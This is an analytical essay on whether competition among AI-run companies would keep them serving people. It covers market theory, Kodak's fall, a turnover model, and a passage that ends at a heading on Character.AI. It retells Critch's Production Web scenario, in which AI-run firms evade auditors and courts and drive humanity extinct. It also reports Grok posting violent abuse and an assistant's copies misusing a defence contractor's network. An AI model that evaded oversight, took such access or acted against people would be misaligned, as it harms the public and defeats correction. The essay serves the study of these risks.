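# Whether competition among AI-run organizations would restore human influence

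## How turnover has limited firms' power, and what an AI-run organization is

In a market economy, powerful firms seldom stay powerful forever. A rival offers something better or cheaper, customers leave, and the old firm shrinks, fails or is acquired. Turnover, the rate at which organizations fail or shrink and others replace them, has helped limit what large companies can do to people, alongside laws, unions and elections.

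AI systems are making a growing share of the decisions inside companies. If they come to make the main decisions in most organizations, turnover might still protect people, since a company that treated its customers badly could lose them whether people or AI ran it. But turnover might also only replace one AI-run company with another.

### Creative destruction

The standard account of turnover comes from the economist Joseph Schumpeter's book *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). In the chapters that circulate as *Creative Destruction* (1950), Schumpeter argued that competition from new products, technologies, sources of supply and types of organization matters more than price competition between firms selling similar goods, which most economists of the time studied. He wrote that competition from innovation strikes existing firms at "their foundations and their very lives". He called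 the process creative destruction because the same innovations that build up new industries ruin old ones.

His example was shopkeeping. A few shops in a neighbourhood can go for years without undercutting one another. Another shop of the same sort may even push prices up, because each shop then has fewer customers and the owners tacitly agree to charge more to make a living. Department stores, mail-order houses and supermarkets break up this arrangement.

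Schumpeter thought that the threat of new competitors would, in many cases, make a firm that was alone in its field behave much as if it already had them. He also thought that lasting monopoly was rare without state support, and that outside public utilities, a single seller could generally keep its position for decades only by not behaving like a monopolist. These pressures did not guarantee customers a good deal in any particular year. Schumpeter wanted to judge the system over decades, and he defended some cartels and price agreements because they protected risky investment.

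Eastman Kodak's history shows that size and foresight can give a firm little protection. *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025) traces the company from its first camera in 1888 to its bankruptcy in January 2012. Kodak sold cameras cheaply, made its money on film, and dominated amateur photography for over a century. In the 1980s it employed more than 145,000 people. Kodak worked on digital photography early, although its fall is usually blamed on ignoring the technology. One of its engineers, Steve Sasson, completed a prototype of the first portable digital camera in 1975. Managers declined to sell it because the pictures were poor, the cost was high, and they doubted that anyone wanted to look at photographs on a television. The company still spent heavily on digital technology over the next decades, and in 2004 and 2005 it had the largest share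 of the American market for digital cameras.

Selling digital cameras did not help Kodak much. Other firms could easily make them too, so prices fell and nobody earned what Kodak had earned on film. Kodak then moved into inkjet printers, hoping to profit from ink as it once had from film. The first of those printers came out in 2007, the same year as Apple's iPhone, and smartphones soon made both the separate camera and the printed picture unnecessary for most people. Kodak had money, research laboratories and early warning of the technology that would replace its main product, and it still went bankrupt, though one bankruptcy doesn't show how often dominant firms fall.

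### What displacement did for people

Kodak's customers bought from someone else and never had to persuade Kodak of anything. Milton Friedman, the economist and defender of free markets, made the general argument in 1962, in a passage that National Review's *A reader sends this along* reproduces. He argued that other sellers protect the consumer from coercion by any one seller, just as other employers protect the employee. The market does so, in his words, "impersonally and without centralized authority". The same reasoning applies to lenders, who can put their money elsewhere, and to engineers who leave to found a competitor when their boss rejects a good idea.

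Friedman also argued, in the essay excerpted in Liberty Fund's *Friedman on Capitalism and Freedom*, that competitive capitalism keeps economic power separate from political power, so that each can offset the other. He called it a necessary condition of political freedom, but explicitly not a sufficient one.

Critics of Friedman had a good reply to the point about coercion, which was that someone free to refuse any particular exchange may not be free to refuse all of them. A worker who can leave any employer, but has to work for some employer, can escape one bad boss but not terms that every boss offers. If every firm in town pays its staff late, changing jobs will not get anyone paid on time. So the freedom to leave protects people only from things on which rivals differ. That limit matters a great deal if AI systems run all the rivals.

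Failure also put resources back into human hands. Eastman Kodak's *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing with the American securities regulator, describes how the company's reorganization plan cancelled all the old shares and issued new ones to creditors when it left bankruptcy. Investors who had backed the plan chose several of the new directors. Two of Kodak's businesses went to the pension plan of its British workers, which gave up claims of about $2.8 billion in the settlement. Financier Worldwide's *Eastman Kodak finally exits bankruptcy* quotes the bankruptcy judge, who called the collapse "a tragedy of American economic life". But people ran the investors' funds and the pension plan, and they could decide what to do with what was left.

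People ran both the companies that fell and the ones that beat them. Kodak's managers, for example, lost to managers at Sony, Canon and Apple. Turnover moved power from one group of people to another, so people were always in charge. The history of fallen companies therefore doesn't show whether competition would return control to people once they had given it up.

Schumpeter expected competition to push out some of the people who had driven it. In a later chapter of *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, he wrote that economic progress was becoming "depersonalized and automatized", as teams of trained specialists turned innovation into routine and committees replaced the individual entrepreneur. He compared the entrepreneur to the medieval knight, who lost his place in warfare as it became more mechanized. Schumpeter had human office workers in mind, and entrepreneurs still have a role despite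 his forecast. But his reasoning holds up, because a contest can continue after the group that used to fight it has lost its role. He also counted new types of organization among the drivers of creative destruction, so an AI-run company that displaced a human-directed one would be an ordinary instance of his theory.

### Degrees of AI control

An AI-run organization is one in which AI systems make the main decisions, whoever owns it. A human-directed organization is one in which people make the main decisions or can overrule them, however much AI it uses. The main decisions are what to produce, where to invest, whom to hire and what to close.

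Real organizations will fall between the two, so it helps to look at single decisions. *Do we have the knowledge we need?* (2026), a workshop paper on decision-making in corporations, splits a company's actions into a trigger, a decision, its execution and an optional stage of control. When a bakery chain has a shop that loses money, the trigger is the sales figures and the decision is to close the shop. Execution means ending the lease and dismissing the staff, and control means that somebody checks the decision and can reverse it.

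At the lowest degree, AI tools work under human managers. For example, software forecasts the shop's sales, and a manager decides whether to close it. *AI is the Strategy* (2025) calls such firms AI-augmented and says many firms are now in this state. A bank may use AI to score borrowers, and an online shop may use it to recommend products, while people still make the overarching decisions, such as which rules to use for setting prices.

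At the next level, the AI system decides and a person approves. The system decides that the shop should close and drafts the letters, and a manager signs them or refuses. The bakery is still human-directed as long as the manager can really refuse. A manager who receives four hundred such decisions a day, and knows only what the system reports about them, will sign them all. The manager's approval is then a formality, and the chain has become AI-run though nobody chose that.

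In a still more automated organization, AI systems make the decisions under a human owner, and nobody reviews the closure. The owner collects the profits and can sell the chain or shut it down, but takes no part in running it. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) explains that company law developed around human managers. Owners give these managers discretion because instructions cannot cover every situation. For example, a manager told to buy materials at a fixed price would miss the saving when the market price fell. Because managers have this discretion, the law places them under duties of loyalty and care. Those duties matter less at the extreme of automation, because human managers have less discretion left.

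In the most extreme case, the business has no human owner. It holds its own assets or belongs to another entity that no person controls. *Development of management systems using artificial intelligence systems and machine learning methods* (2025) reports an analysis by the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who found that company law in several jurisdictions already allows structures in which an algorithm could operate a company. A few startups already aim to operate largely autonomously, though they have human founders.

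An organization's autonomy is separate from the capability of its AI systems. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify AI agents, makes this distinction for individual systems, defining autonomy as how far an agent acts without its user's involvement and capability as how well it performs on tests. For an organization, autonomy is how far it acts without human approval or human labour. A company with a highly capable AI system has little autonomy if the system must submit every proposal to a board for approval. A vending machine business run by an ordinary program may be highly autonomous if the program stocks, prices and relocates the machines without supervision.

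### What "human influence" can mean

People who ask whether competition would preserve human influence may mean different things by "influence". One is human direction, meaning that people decide what organizations do. People could lose it by delegating key decisions to AI systems, which *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, lists among those risks. People might then feel disempowered, or unable to shape their own lives.

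An organization serves people when it produces what they want, whether or not people direct it. A shopper who cares only about good bread at a fair price has no reason to ask who chose the recipe. Organizations that people direct can also fail to serve the public. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, the English crown created many monopolies. People ran all of them, and Schumpeter thought the public's anger at how they exploited buyers was fully justified.

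Human influence can also mean a chance for people to regain control when an organization fails. Its buildings, equipment and customers become available, but only people who still have the money and skill could take them over and use them to run a business of their own.

Pluralism means that power in a society is spread over several independent organizations with different aims, so that none can impose its own. Having many organizations is not enough if they all answer to one owner or all pursue the same end. Pluralism does not require that people hold any of the power, so it could exist in a world where AI systems ran everything.

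Suppose three AI-run companies deliver all of a city's groceries, and competition between them makes food cheaper and fresher. One misjudges demand and goes bankrupt. Within the hour, another AI-run company has bought its warehouses, outbidding a group of former grocers who wanted to start again. Residents have excellent service but no say in how the companies run, and the chance for people to run part of the business again has passed. Whether the city has pluralism depends on whether the companies would press the city council for different rules or all for the same ones, which shoppers cannot tell from grocery prices.

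There are three positions on what competition among AI-run organizations would do. One holds that competition would protect people, because an organization that served them badly would lose customers and money to one that served them better. Another holds that turnover would change nothing that matters, because each failed AI-run organization would be replaced by another like it. The most pessimistic holds that competition would make organizations more autonomous and longer-lasting, because those that waited for human approval or paid for human labour would lose to those that did not.

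## The case that rivalry would keep AI-run organizations serving people

No single writer has made the whole case that competition would protect people from AI-run organizations. Its parts come from people in economics, law and computer science, and from a science-fiction novelist. They disagree about how capable AI will become and how soon, but they all believe that if an organization has rivals, as Kodak did, people can get decent treatment from it without controlling it or having its goodwill.

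### Two sellers without staff

Suppose two companies sell glasses online. AI systems run both, machines grind the lenses, and no human works at either. A pair costs each company $40 to make and deliver. A thousand people a week want a pair, will pay up to $100, and buy from whichever company is cheaper. If the prices are equal, half buy from each.

Both companies start at $100, and each earns $30,000 a week by selling 500 pairs at a profit of $60. If one drops its price to $99, all thousand buyers switch to it, and it earns $59,000 while the other earns nothing. The other company can win them back at $98 and earn $58,000. Each company can still gain by undercutting the other at $80 or $50, so the cuts continue until the price reaches $41, just above cost. Each then earns $500 a week, and cutting another dollar would eliminate its profit.

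At $100, the two companies together made a profit of $60,000 a week. At $41 they make $1,000, and the buyers keep the other $59,000. Buyers get this saving even if neither AI system cares about people who need spectacles.

Economists call this Bertrand competition. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. They imagine that world output grows by 10% a year and reaches $672 trillion by 2045, about six times what it is now. Four leading AI companies have automated roughly 6% of the economy, and each takes in $10 trillion a year. Rivalry holds their profit margins to about 1%, similar to those of American grocery stores. Each company then earns $100 billion, no more than the most profitable technology firms earn today, and nearly all the gain from automation goes to others.

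Goldstein and Salib describe this as one possible future and do not call it the most likely. They admit that the gain might not reach ordinary people, because a company elsewhere in the supply chain could capture it.

The spectacles example works only if buyers can compare the products, each company can make enough for everyone, the companies do not coordinate, and the buyers have money. With AI-run companies, the main worries are that the companies will coordinate and that buyers will lack money. Two pricing systems that continuously track each other's prices might both stay at $100, because a price cut wins no customers if the rival matches it at once. And people who had lost their wages to companies like these might not have $41.

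The usual answer to the worry about coordination is that if two companies charge $100 for a product that costs them $40, a third could enter and take the whole market by charging $90. Schumpeter's shopkeepers count against that answer, because another shop of the same sort only joined their tacit arrangement. A third spectacles company would help buyers only if its pricing system behaved differently from the existing two. The answer to the worry about money is that people could live off what they own, but they would then depend heavily on property law.

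### Why one supplier might not take the whole market

The spectacles example also leaves out the cost of the factories. If each company had spent $5 million on its factory, it would need nearly two centuries to earn that back at a profit of $500 a week. One company would leave, or would never have entered, and the other could charge $100 again.

A market is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two firms could. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, the condition is that

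C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

however the two firms divide the quantity between them. If a single factory can make all thousand pairs a week, the condition holds, because supplying everyone from one factory saves the $5 million that the second would cost.

AI models look like a product of this kind, since training one costs a great deal and answering one more question costs very little. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, concluded that the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly. Most AI-run companies would probably rent a model from a supplier, and a sole supplier could raise its fees until it had taken the $59,000 a week that the price war gave to the buyers.

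Goldstein and Salib expect many suppliers instead, first because the market is large relative to training costs. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost roughly $100 million to train, and some people estimate that GPT-5 cost $1 billion. But OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. In a market that large, a rival could earn back its training costs without winning every customer.

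Training a model of a given quality also gets cheaper quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost halves every eight months. At that rate, a $1 billion model today would cost about $16 million in four years. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model for just over $5 million, and V3 performed far better than GPT-4. Critics objected that this figure leaves out the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now copy what DeepSeek worked out.

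Followers have another advantage. Doubling a model's performance can take a thousand times the computing power or more, so a company that settles for slightly less than the best can spend far less. Goldstein and Salib compare this with the railways, which would not have had much of a monopoly if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months.

They also doubt that a large user base locks in an AI company's lead. The most important method of improving models is now reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. Engineers can build such problems without any users, so companies depend less on their users' conversations for training data. Those conversations once seemed to give AI companies an advantage like that of a social network, which becomes more useful with each new member.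 Customers also have different tastes, and some pay for two models because one writes better code and the other is better at mathematics.

Google's experience supports them. In 2017 it invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and it had the money and computers to exploit it, but OpenAI and Anthropic still got ahead.

However, models are only one layer of the industry. The LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* points out that a company that owns cloud infrastructure can favour its own models and applications over its competitors'. Goldstein and Salib leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis. They accept that those markets are more concentrated, and note that AMD, Intel and Google are trying to challenge the chipmaker Nvidia. This reply is weak, because an AI-run company needs computers as much as it needs a model.

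Being six months behind may also matter more in some businesses than in others. A spectacles company could manage well with a six-month-old AI model. A trading firm might lose every deal to a competitor with a slightly better one, and cheap models that trail the best would not help it.

Having more suppliers could also be dangerous. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita of the University of Chicago and his colleagues modelled companies racing to build AI that matches people across most mental work. They found that a high degree of competition can make the race riskier, because whatever a company puts into speed can't go into safety, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Goldstein and Salib say they are very sympathetic to worries about catastrophe, but treat them as separate from the question of market power. The two are connected for the spectacles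 buyer, because the competition that keeps models cheap may also make them less safe.

### AI systems that inform on one another

Low prices do buyers little good if the seller cheats. One of the spectacles companies could cut its costs to $30 with a lens coating that slowly damages the eyes, and no buyer would notice for years. In markets that people run, someone such as a competitor or an opposing lawyer often has a reason to look for this kind of cheating.

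David Brin, a scientist and science-fiction writer, wants AI systems to have the same reason. Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, sums up his Wired article *Give Every AI a Soul, or Else*. He thinks nearly everyone in the field assumes that AI systems will be the slaves of corporations, spread everywhere like an invasive blob, or merge into one all-powerful machine, and he expects all three to end in disaster. In later posts, he compares the large AI companies and other powerful institutions to feudal lords in their castles. He doubts that government regulation, which he compares to a king, could keep up with systems that rewrite themselves in seconds.

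His alternative is many separate AI systems, each with its own identity, that earn rewards for exposing one another's misconduct. Jacobs' *If When podcast interview with David Brin transcript* (2023) calls this "reciprocal accountability". If the lens coating were harmful, the rival company's AI system could buy a pair, test it and report the result. It would collect part of the fine and probably gain many of the customers. People would only have to pay the system that proved its accusation, so they would not need to be cleverer than either one. American law already gives people who expose fraud against the federal government a similar reward, a share of the money it recovers.

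Rewards and penalties have to reach the system that earned them, and this is harder with AI systems than with lawyers. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a household whose AI assistant offers to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and brings in a cluster of cheap agents to survey nearby networks. Three months later the FBI visits, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. By then the cheap agents no longer exist and nobody can trace the copy that approved the plan, so an informer could not say which system to punish.

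Their remedy is to hold a company responsible for what happens. Humans would own the company, AI systems would run it, and each of its legal acts would carry a digital certificate unique to it. The company that sold the coating would pay, whichever copy approved it. This would give Brin the separate identities he needs, at least for organizations that register.

Mutual policing could also fail because companies can gain more by staying silent. If both spectacles companies use the harmful coating, neither gains from an investigation into coatings. Brin relies on large numbers of companies and rewards for informing to break up such arrangements. Fifty companies would find it harder than two to keep a secret, and a large enough reward gives each of them a reason to talk before the others do. But that only works if the companies act independently, which is doubtful if they all run on copies of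 the same model.

Somebody also has to judge the accusations. Courts already choose imperfectly between expert witnesses whose science the judge cannot follow. Choosing would be harder still if only AI-run laboratories could test the coating and they disagreed.

### Shared law instead of shared values

Informers need rules to appeal to. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should put more effort into getting those rules right than into giving AI systems human values. He wrote that his students wanted robots to be weak, short-lived and low in status, while experts at a workshop wanted them to have the right values, and he thought both groups were overlooking the importance of law.

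Hanson asked readers to imagine having to move to another country. They would want to know people there, to find useful things at low prices, and to be safe from theft and violence. Few would choose a country based on how its inhabitants answered a survey of values. He thought the same standards should apply to robots. If an AI-run company achieves its goals mainly through trade, its customers have little reason to care what its ultimate goals are.

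For a time when robots are far more capable than people, Hanson changed the comparison to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they need the locals to respect their property. Hanson hoped that AI systems would use the same law among themselves as with people. Companies that trade with one another need secure contracts and ownership. If one of them could seize a retiree's shares, the others would have reason to worry about their own. In an economy growing by 10% a year, savings growing at the same rate would multiply more than sixfold in twenty years. People with no savings would get nothing from this arrangement unless somebody provided for them.

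Law has a practical advantage over values because outsiders can check whether a company obeys it, as when a court finds out whether the company paid its debts. Hardly anyone can find out whether a company means well. In a later post on Overcoming Bias, *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson considered the philosopher David Chalmers's ideal of AI systems that people could prove would always have benign values, along with every system those systems went on to build. He thought it would be much easier than this for each generation to pay the next to keep particular loyalties, and to enforce the contracts.

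Readers of both posts objected. One asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips, a standard example of a harmless-sounding goal that leaves no room for people. Another pointed out that property is only a social convention.

Arbel and colleagues offer a partial answer to the paperclip objection. An AI-run company needs money and computing power whatever its goal is. Paying damages for harming someone would leave it with less of both, so it has a reason to take precautions even if none of its AI systems care about the law. This works as long as courts can make the company pay. A company that had grown more powerful than the courts could refuse to pay and keep pursuing its goal.

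The point about convention is harder to answer. A law can protect one group's property without protecting another's. European settlers in North America enforced contracts among themselves while they took land from the people already living there, and their own titles seemed no less secure to them. AI-run companies could likewise strictly enforce property law among themselves but exclude human owners. Hanson's argument holds only if the law makes that exclusion difficult or damaging to the companies.

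The reader who raised the paperclips thought that fair markets had existed only where something stopped powerful people from cheating, and that this might happen again if many AI systems competed with one another. Shared law would then depend on there being several strong organizations with different aims, each of which might oppose a change in property law that would favour the others. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose strengthening the incentive to trade by giving AI systems themselves the right to own property, make contracts and sue.

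### Why companies might keep people in charge

Price wars, informers and property law would matter most in a world where AI systems already ran most organizations. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that competition would create such a world soon. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric power until owners rearranged whole buildings around production lines, nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Companies using AI also have to change how they work, and much of what their staff know has never been written down.

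Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies that hand control to AI too early to suffer from its failures. One of their examples is a tool made by the medical software company Epic to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been predicting sepsis from the treatment for sepsis. A hospital that had let it make decisions unsupervised would have harmed patients and faced lawsuits. They conclude that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense".

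Self-driving cars are the essay's main evidence that markets reward caution. Waymo expanded carefully and had the best safety record. Cruise moved faster, had worse results and lost its licence, and it was about to close when the essay appeared. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. These are only a few companies, though, and regulators took away Cruise's licence. The cases therefore support the narrower claim that competition rewards safety when a public authority can shut down careless companies.

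Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to control AI through audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong, limits on what a system can access, and automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading on stock exchanges. They do not think a person should approve every decision. They expect that such approval would become a formality, or that organizations requiring it would lose to less safe competitors. They predict that supervising AI will make up a growing share of human work. An organization that worked this way could still be directed by people.

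The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, replied that the most aggressive users of a technology determine how fast it spreads, and careful users matter less. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, though few hospitals had formally adopted it. It also cites a survey in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. The group's strongest example against Narayanan and Kapoor is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. After an update, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it questions.

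But people can use AI widely without giving up control. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still chooses the treatment. Narayanan and Kapoor also noted that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. That figure is old, and AI systems now do far more work. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they replied to critics that better models would not remove many of the limits on AI, because those limits come from organizations and laws, not the technology.

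Grok is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor, because customers saw the failure and mostly stayed. They accept that markets can fail in this way. Their example is social media, where recommendation systems may have done a good deal of harm, but nobody can easily trace a particular injury to a particular product. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendations, and safety did not decide who won. Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation wherever companies can make other people bear the consequences of their failures, as American meatpackers and steamboat owners once did. In the Capitalisn't podcast episode *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI with Arvind Narayanan*, the host asked whether a race with China might override the usual checks on new technology, and Narayanan agreed that this was something to worry about.

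Their argument about slow adoption applies mainly to existing organizations. In a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they concede that slow adoption gives no protection against criminals, who can use a new AI system without first reorganizing a company. A new business built around AI from the start also has less to reorganize. It would still face regulators, customers and lawsuits, but it could skip much of the slow change that held back the electrified factory.

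### What people would get

If all this worked, people would pay close to production cost for spectacles. They could choose among several suppliers, and a company that used a harmful coating would risk exposure by a competitor. People who owned shares or savings would keep them. These outcomes would serve people, and they could come with pluralism.

Human direction is hardly part of this case, because buying a company's products gives nobody a say in running it. Only Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge, because they think handing over control leads to costly mistakes. If AI systems came to make fewer mistakes than human managers, the same market pressure would favour handing over more control. Hanson accepted a smaller role for people from the start. In the distant future he describes, people have a comfortable but not central place in the world, and they watch what the robots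 do with it.

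## The case that turnover would only replace one AI-run organization with another

A buyer who learns about the harmful lens coating can switch to the other spectacles company, which AI also runs. Her next pair is safer, but she has no more say than before. If the same were true across the economy, companies could fail as often as they do now without people ever regaining control.

Most of the argument for this view comes from two works, although neither is mainly about companies failing. One tells a story about companies that automate themselves, and the other explains why institutions have served people at all.

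### The Production Web

The story comes from Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), an online essay for people who study catastrophic risks from AI. "Multipolar" means involving several powerful actors instead of one.

The scenario begins with a new algorithm that can both handle language and plan. Competing technology companies build it into management software, which reads a firm's accounts, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can also direct their staff and even settle quarrels. As it spreads through nearly every industry, firms that don't adopt it fall behind, and it replaces managers at various levels, sometimes including the chief executive.

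The most automated firms negotiate fastest, and they increasingly trade with one another. Companies in materials, property, construction and utilities join with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, until the group, called the Production Web, needs nothing from outside companies. One member develops software that can do engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of the web's human workers have left with generous retirement packages.

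People live well at this stage because goods are plentiful and very cheap. Each company's goal is roughly to maximize production in its industry. But its actual goal is encoded in a huge network of numbers that early training tuned to produce good business results, and nobody can interpret it. Because human-run banks are too slow for them, the companies switch to digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. The courts can do little because antitrust policy is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are paying low prices.

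By the time everyone realizes that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies use up or ruin farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, and humanity dies out.

Critch then retells the story with the parts rearranged, but the ending is the same each time. In one version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. In a much faster version, software-run organizations that trade in a new digital currency start building mines and factories within six months.

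Critch says these versions share a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if someone wanders off for a moment, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the group still arrives even if different people take the lead along the way.

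In the Production Web, competitive pressure keeps the process going. If a court closes the web's largest construction company, its customers still need buildings, so another company takes the orders and probably buys the machinery. If the company instead brings back human managers and they negotiate more slowly, the orders still go to a rival. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the idea, commented as tkgilbert that roles in a market, such as producer and consumer, explain these outcomes better than the conduct of particular firms. Critch therefore thinks that fixing or shutting down individual companies will not be enough, and might be harder than changing the conditions they all work under.

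Critch's story is not evidence that any of this will happen, and the shared ending of its versions means little because he wrote them all. The ending also depends on AI systems having goals that nobody would have chosen. If owners could reliably make their systems protect people, humanity would have no obvious reason to die out. Critch accepts that giving every system strong preferences against pushing people aside would help, and he also wants weaker competitive pressure.

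In the earlier part of the story, people could stop directing companies even if no AI system misbehaved. Managers would hand over their work because the software does it well and rival companies are handing over work too. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call risks of this type systemic because they come from interactions among many systems.

### Why institutions needed people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that one reason companies and governments have treated people as well as they have is that they needed them. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas gain by supplying it, and she has the money mainly because somebody needs her work too. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and for over a century roughly 60% of American output went to labour.

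People exert influence deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible influence may matter more. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate, and even a dictatorship depends on guards who might refuse an order.

If AI systems could do nearly all the work that institutions now need people for, institutions would lose one reason to look after people. Companies would come under pressure to let AI systems choose investments and suppliers, because the systems would eventually choose faster and better. A human expert takes years to train, while a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing and pays no minimum wage or social security contributions for the copy.

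The owner of a haulage firm might keep twenty human dispatchers because she thinks people should make routing decisions. If a rival's AI system plans routes more cheaply, her customers will move to the rival. Within a few years she will have either dismissed the dispatchers or sold her trucks to a company that never employed any. Kulveit and colleagues expect that, at every level of society, those who resist replacing people with AI will lose their places to those who don't.

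Kulveit and colleagues note that even the worst institutions of the past relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs. An army that starved its soldiers, for example, tended to lose. Turnover therefore removed some of the institutions that were worst for people. If an institution did not need people, it could treat them terribly without becoming more likely to fail, unless customers, courts or voters punished it.

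Voters might tell the government to step in. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because the government would also be losing its need for people. They compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their taxpayers and can more easily ignore them. If a government taxed AI-run companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a government that no longer needed them. Companies could also use their profits to influence politics, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

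The comparison with oil states has exceptions. Norway has earned a great deal from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy, but it was already one before it found the oil. People may therefore do better if they secure their rights while institutions still need people.

Nobody has measured how far this process has gone. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, which would also give a rough idea of how many organizations have become AI-run.

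### A model of entry and exit

Neither work gives numbers for how the mix of organizations would change. The following model is not from either work, and its figures are invented for illustration.

Suppose 100 organizations enter an economy each year, 20 of them human-directed and 80 AI-run, and 10% of the existing organizations of each kind fail each year. The number of human-directed organizations levels off at 200, because at that point 20 fail each year and 20 enter. AI-run organizations level off at 800 for the same reason, so people end up directing 20% of all organizations.

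The same calculation with other failure rates gives these results:

| Human-directed organizations that fail each year | AI-run organizations that fail each year | Human-directed organizations in the end | AI-run organizations in the end | Human-directed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| 20% | 20% | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| 15% | 5% | 133 | 1,600 | 7.7% |
| 30% | 10% | 67 | 800 | 7.7% |

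Doubling the failure rates of both AI-run and human-directed organizations halves the number of organizations but does not change the human-directed share. That share falls to 7.7% when human-directed organizations fail three times as often as AI-run ones.

In general, let s be the share of entrants that are human-directed, h the yearly failure rate of human-directed organizations, and a the yearly failure rate of AI-run ones. The human-directed share settles at

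(s ÷ h) / (s ÷ h + (1 − s) ÷ a)

Doubling both failure rates, h and a, doesn't change where the share settles, because the twos cancel. The settling point depends only on the mix of entrants and the ratio of h to a.

Turnover does affect how quickly the share of organizations directed by people reaches its long-run level. If people start out in charge, faster turnover makes their share fall faster. Suppose an economy starts at its final size and people direct every organization in it. If 10% of organizations fail each year, people still direct 48% of them after ten years. If 20% fail each year, they direct only 29%.

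The model doesn't account for the size of organizations. A single AI-run company could produce more than a thousand human-directed bakeries combined, so people might direct 20% of organizations but only a tiny part of the economy.

The argument also leaves out organizations that switch between human and AI direction while still operating, as the haulage firm does if its owner gives in. Suppose both kinds fail at 10% a year, and each year another 10% of human-directed organizations hand their main decisions to AI. The human-directed share then settles at 10% instead of 20%. Faster turnover would raise that share. If 20% of both kinds failed each year, it would settle at 13%, because fewer human-directed organizations would last long enough to hand over control. The claim that turnover makes no difference to the final mix therefore holds only if organizations rarely switch.

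### What a failed company leaves behind

In the model, a failed organization disappears, but in reality somebody has to decide who gets its assets. At that point, people might take over an AI-run organization without having to outcompete it.

Many American companies in trouble file for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets them keep operating under court supervision while they deal with their creditors. They can sell the business during the case to pay their debts, but the money often falls far short. The owner of the job websites CareerBuilder and Monster blamed AI for their failure. Noteholders and lenders owed nearly $363 million shared about $33.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *CareerBuilder, Job Website Toppled by AI, Wraps Liquidation* (2025).

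Creditors can also take the business itself, as Kodak's did. Bloomberg Law's *FAT Brands Reaches Bankruptcy Sale Agreements for All Brands* (2026) reports that lenders to the bankrupt restaurant group won most of its brands in exchange for debt it owed them. Sometimes an outsider takes charge first. The law firm Jenner & Block (2025) describes how a trustee, Claudia Springer, filled gaps in the management of Epic! Creations and two other companies, then sold the business for more than $97 million in just over nine months.

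People can therefore regain influence as creditors, buyers or trustees. But if an AI-run fund had lent to the restaurant group, the same procedure would have given that fund the brands.

Kodak's creditors still needed people to manage the company after they became its owners. The buyer of an AI-run company could get its management along with the other assets, as software that already runs the business. Replacing that software with people would take time and money, and a buyer who only wanted profits would have little reason to do it.

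### The sale of Character.AI

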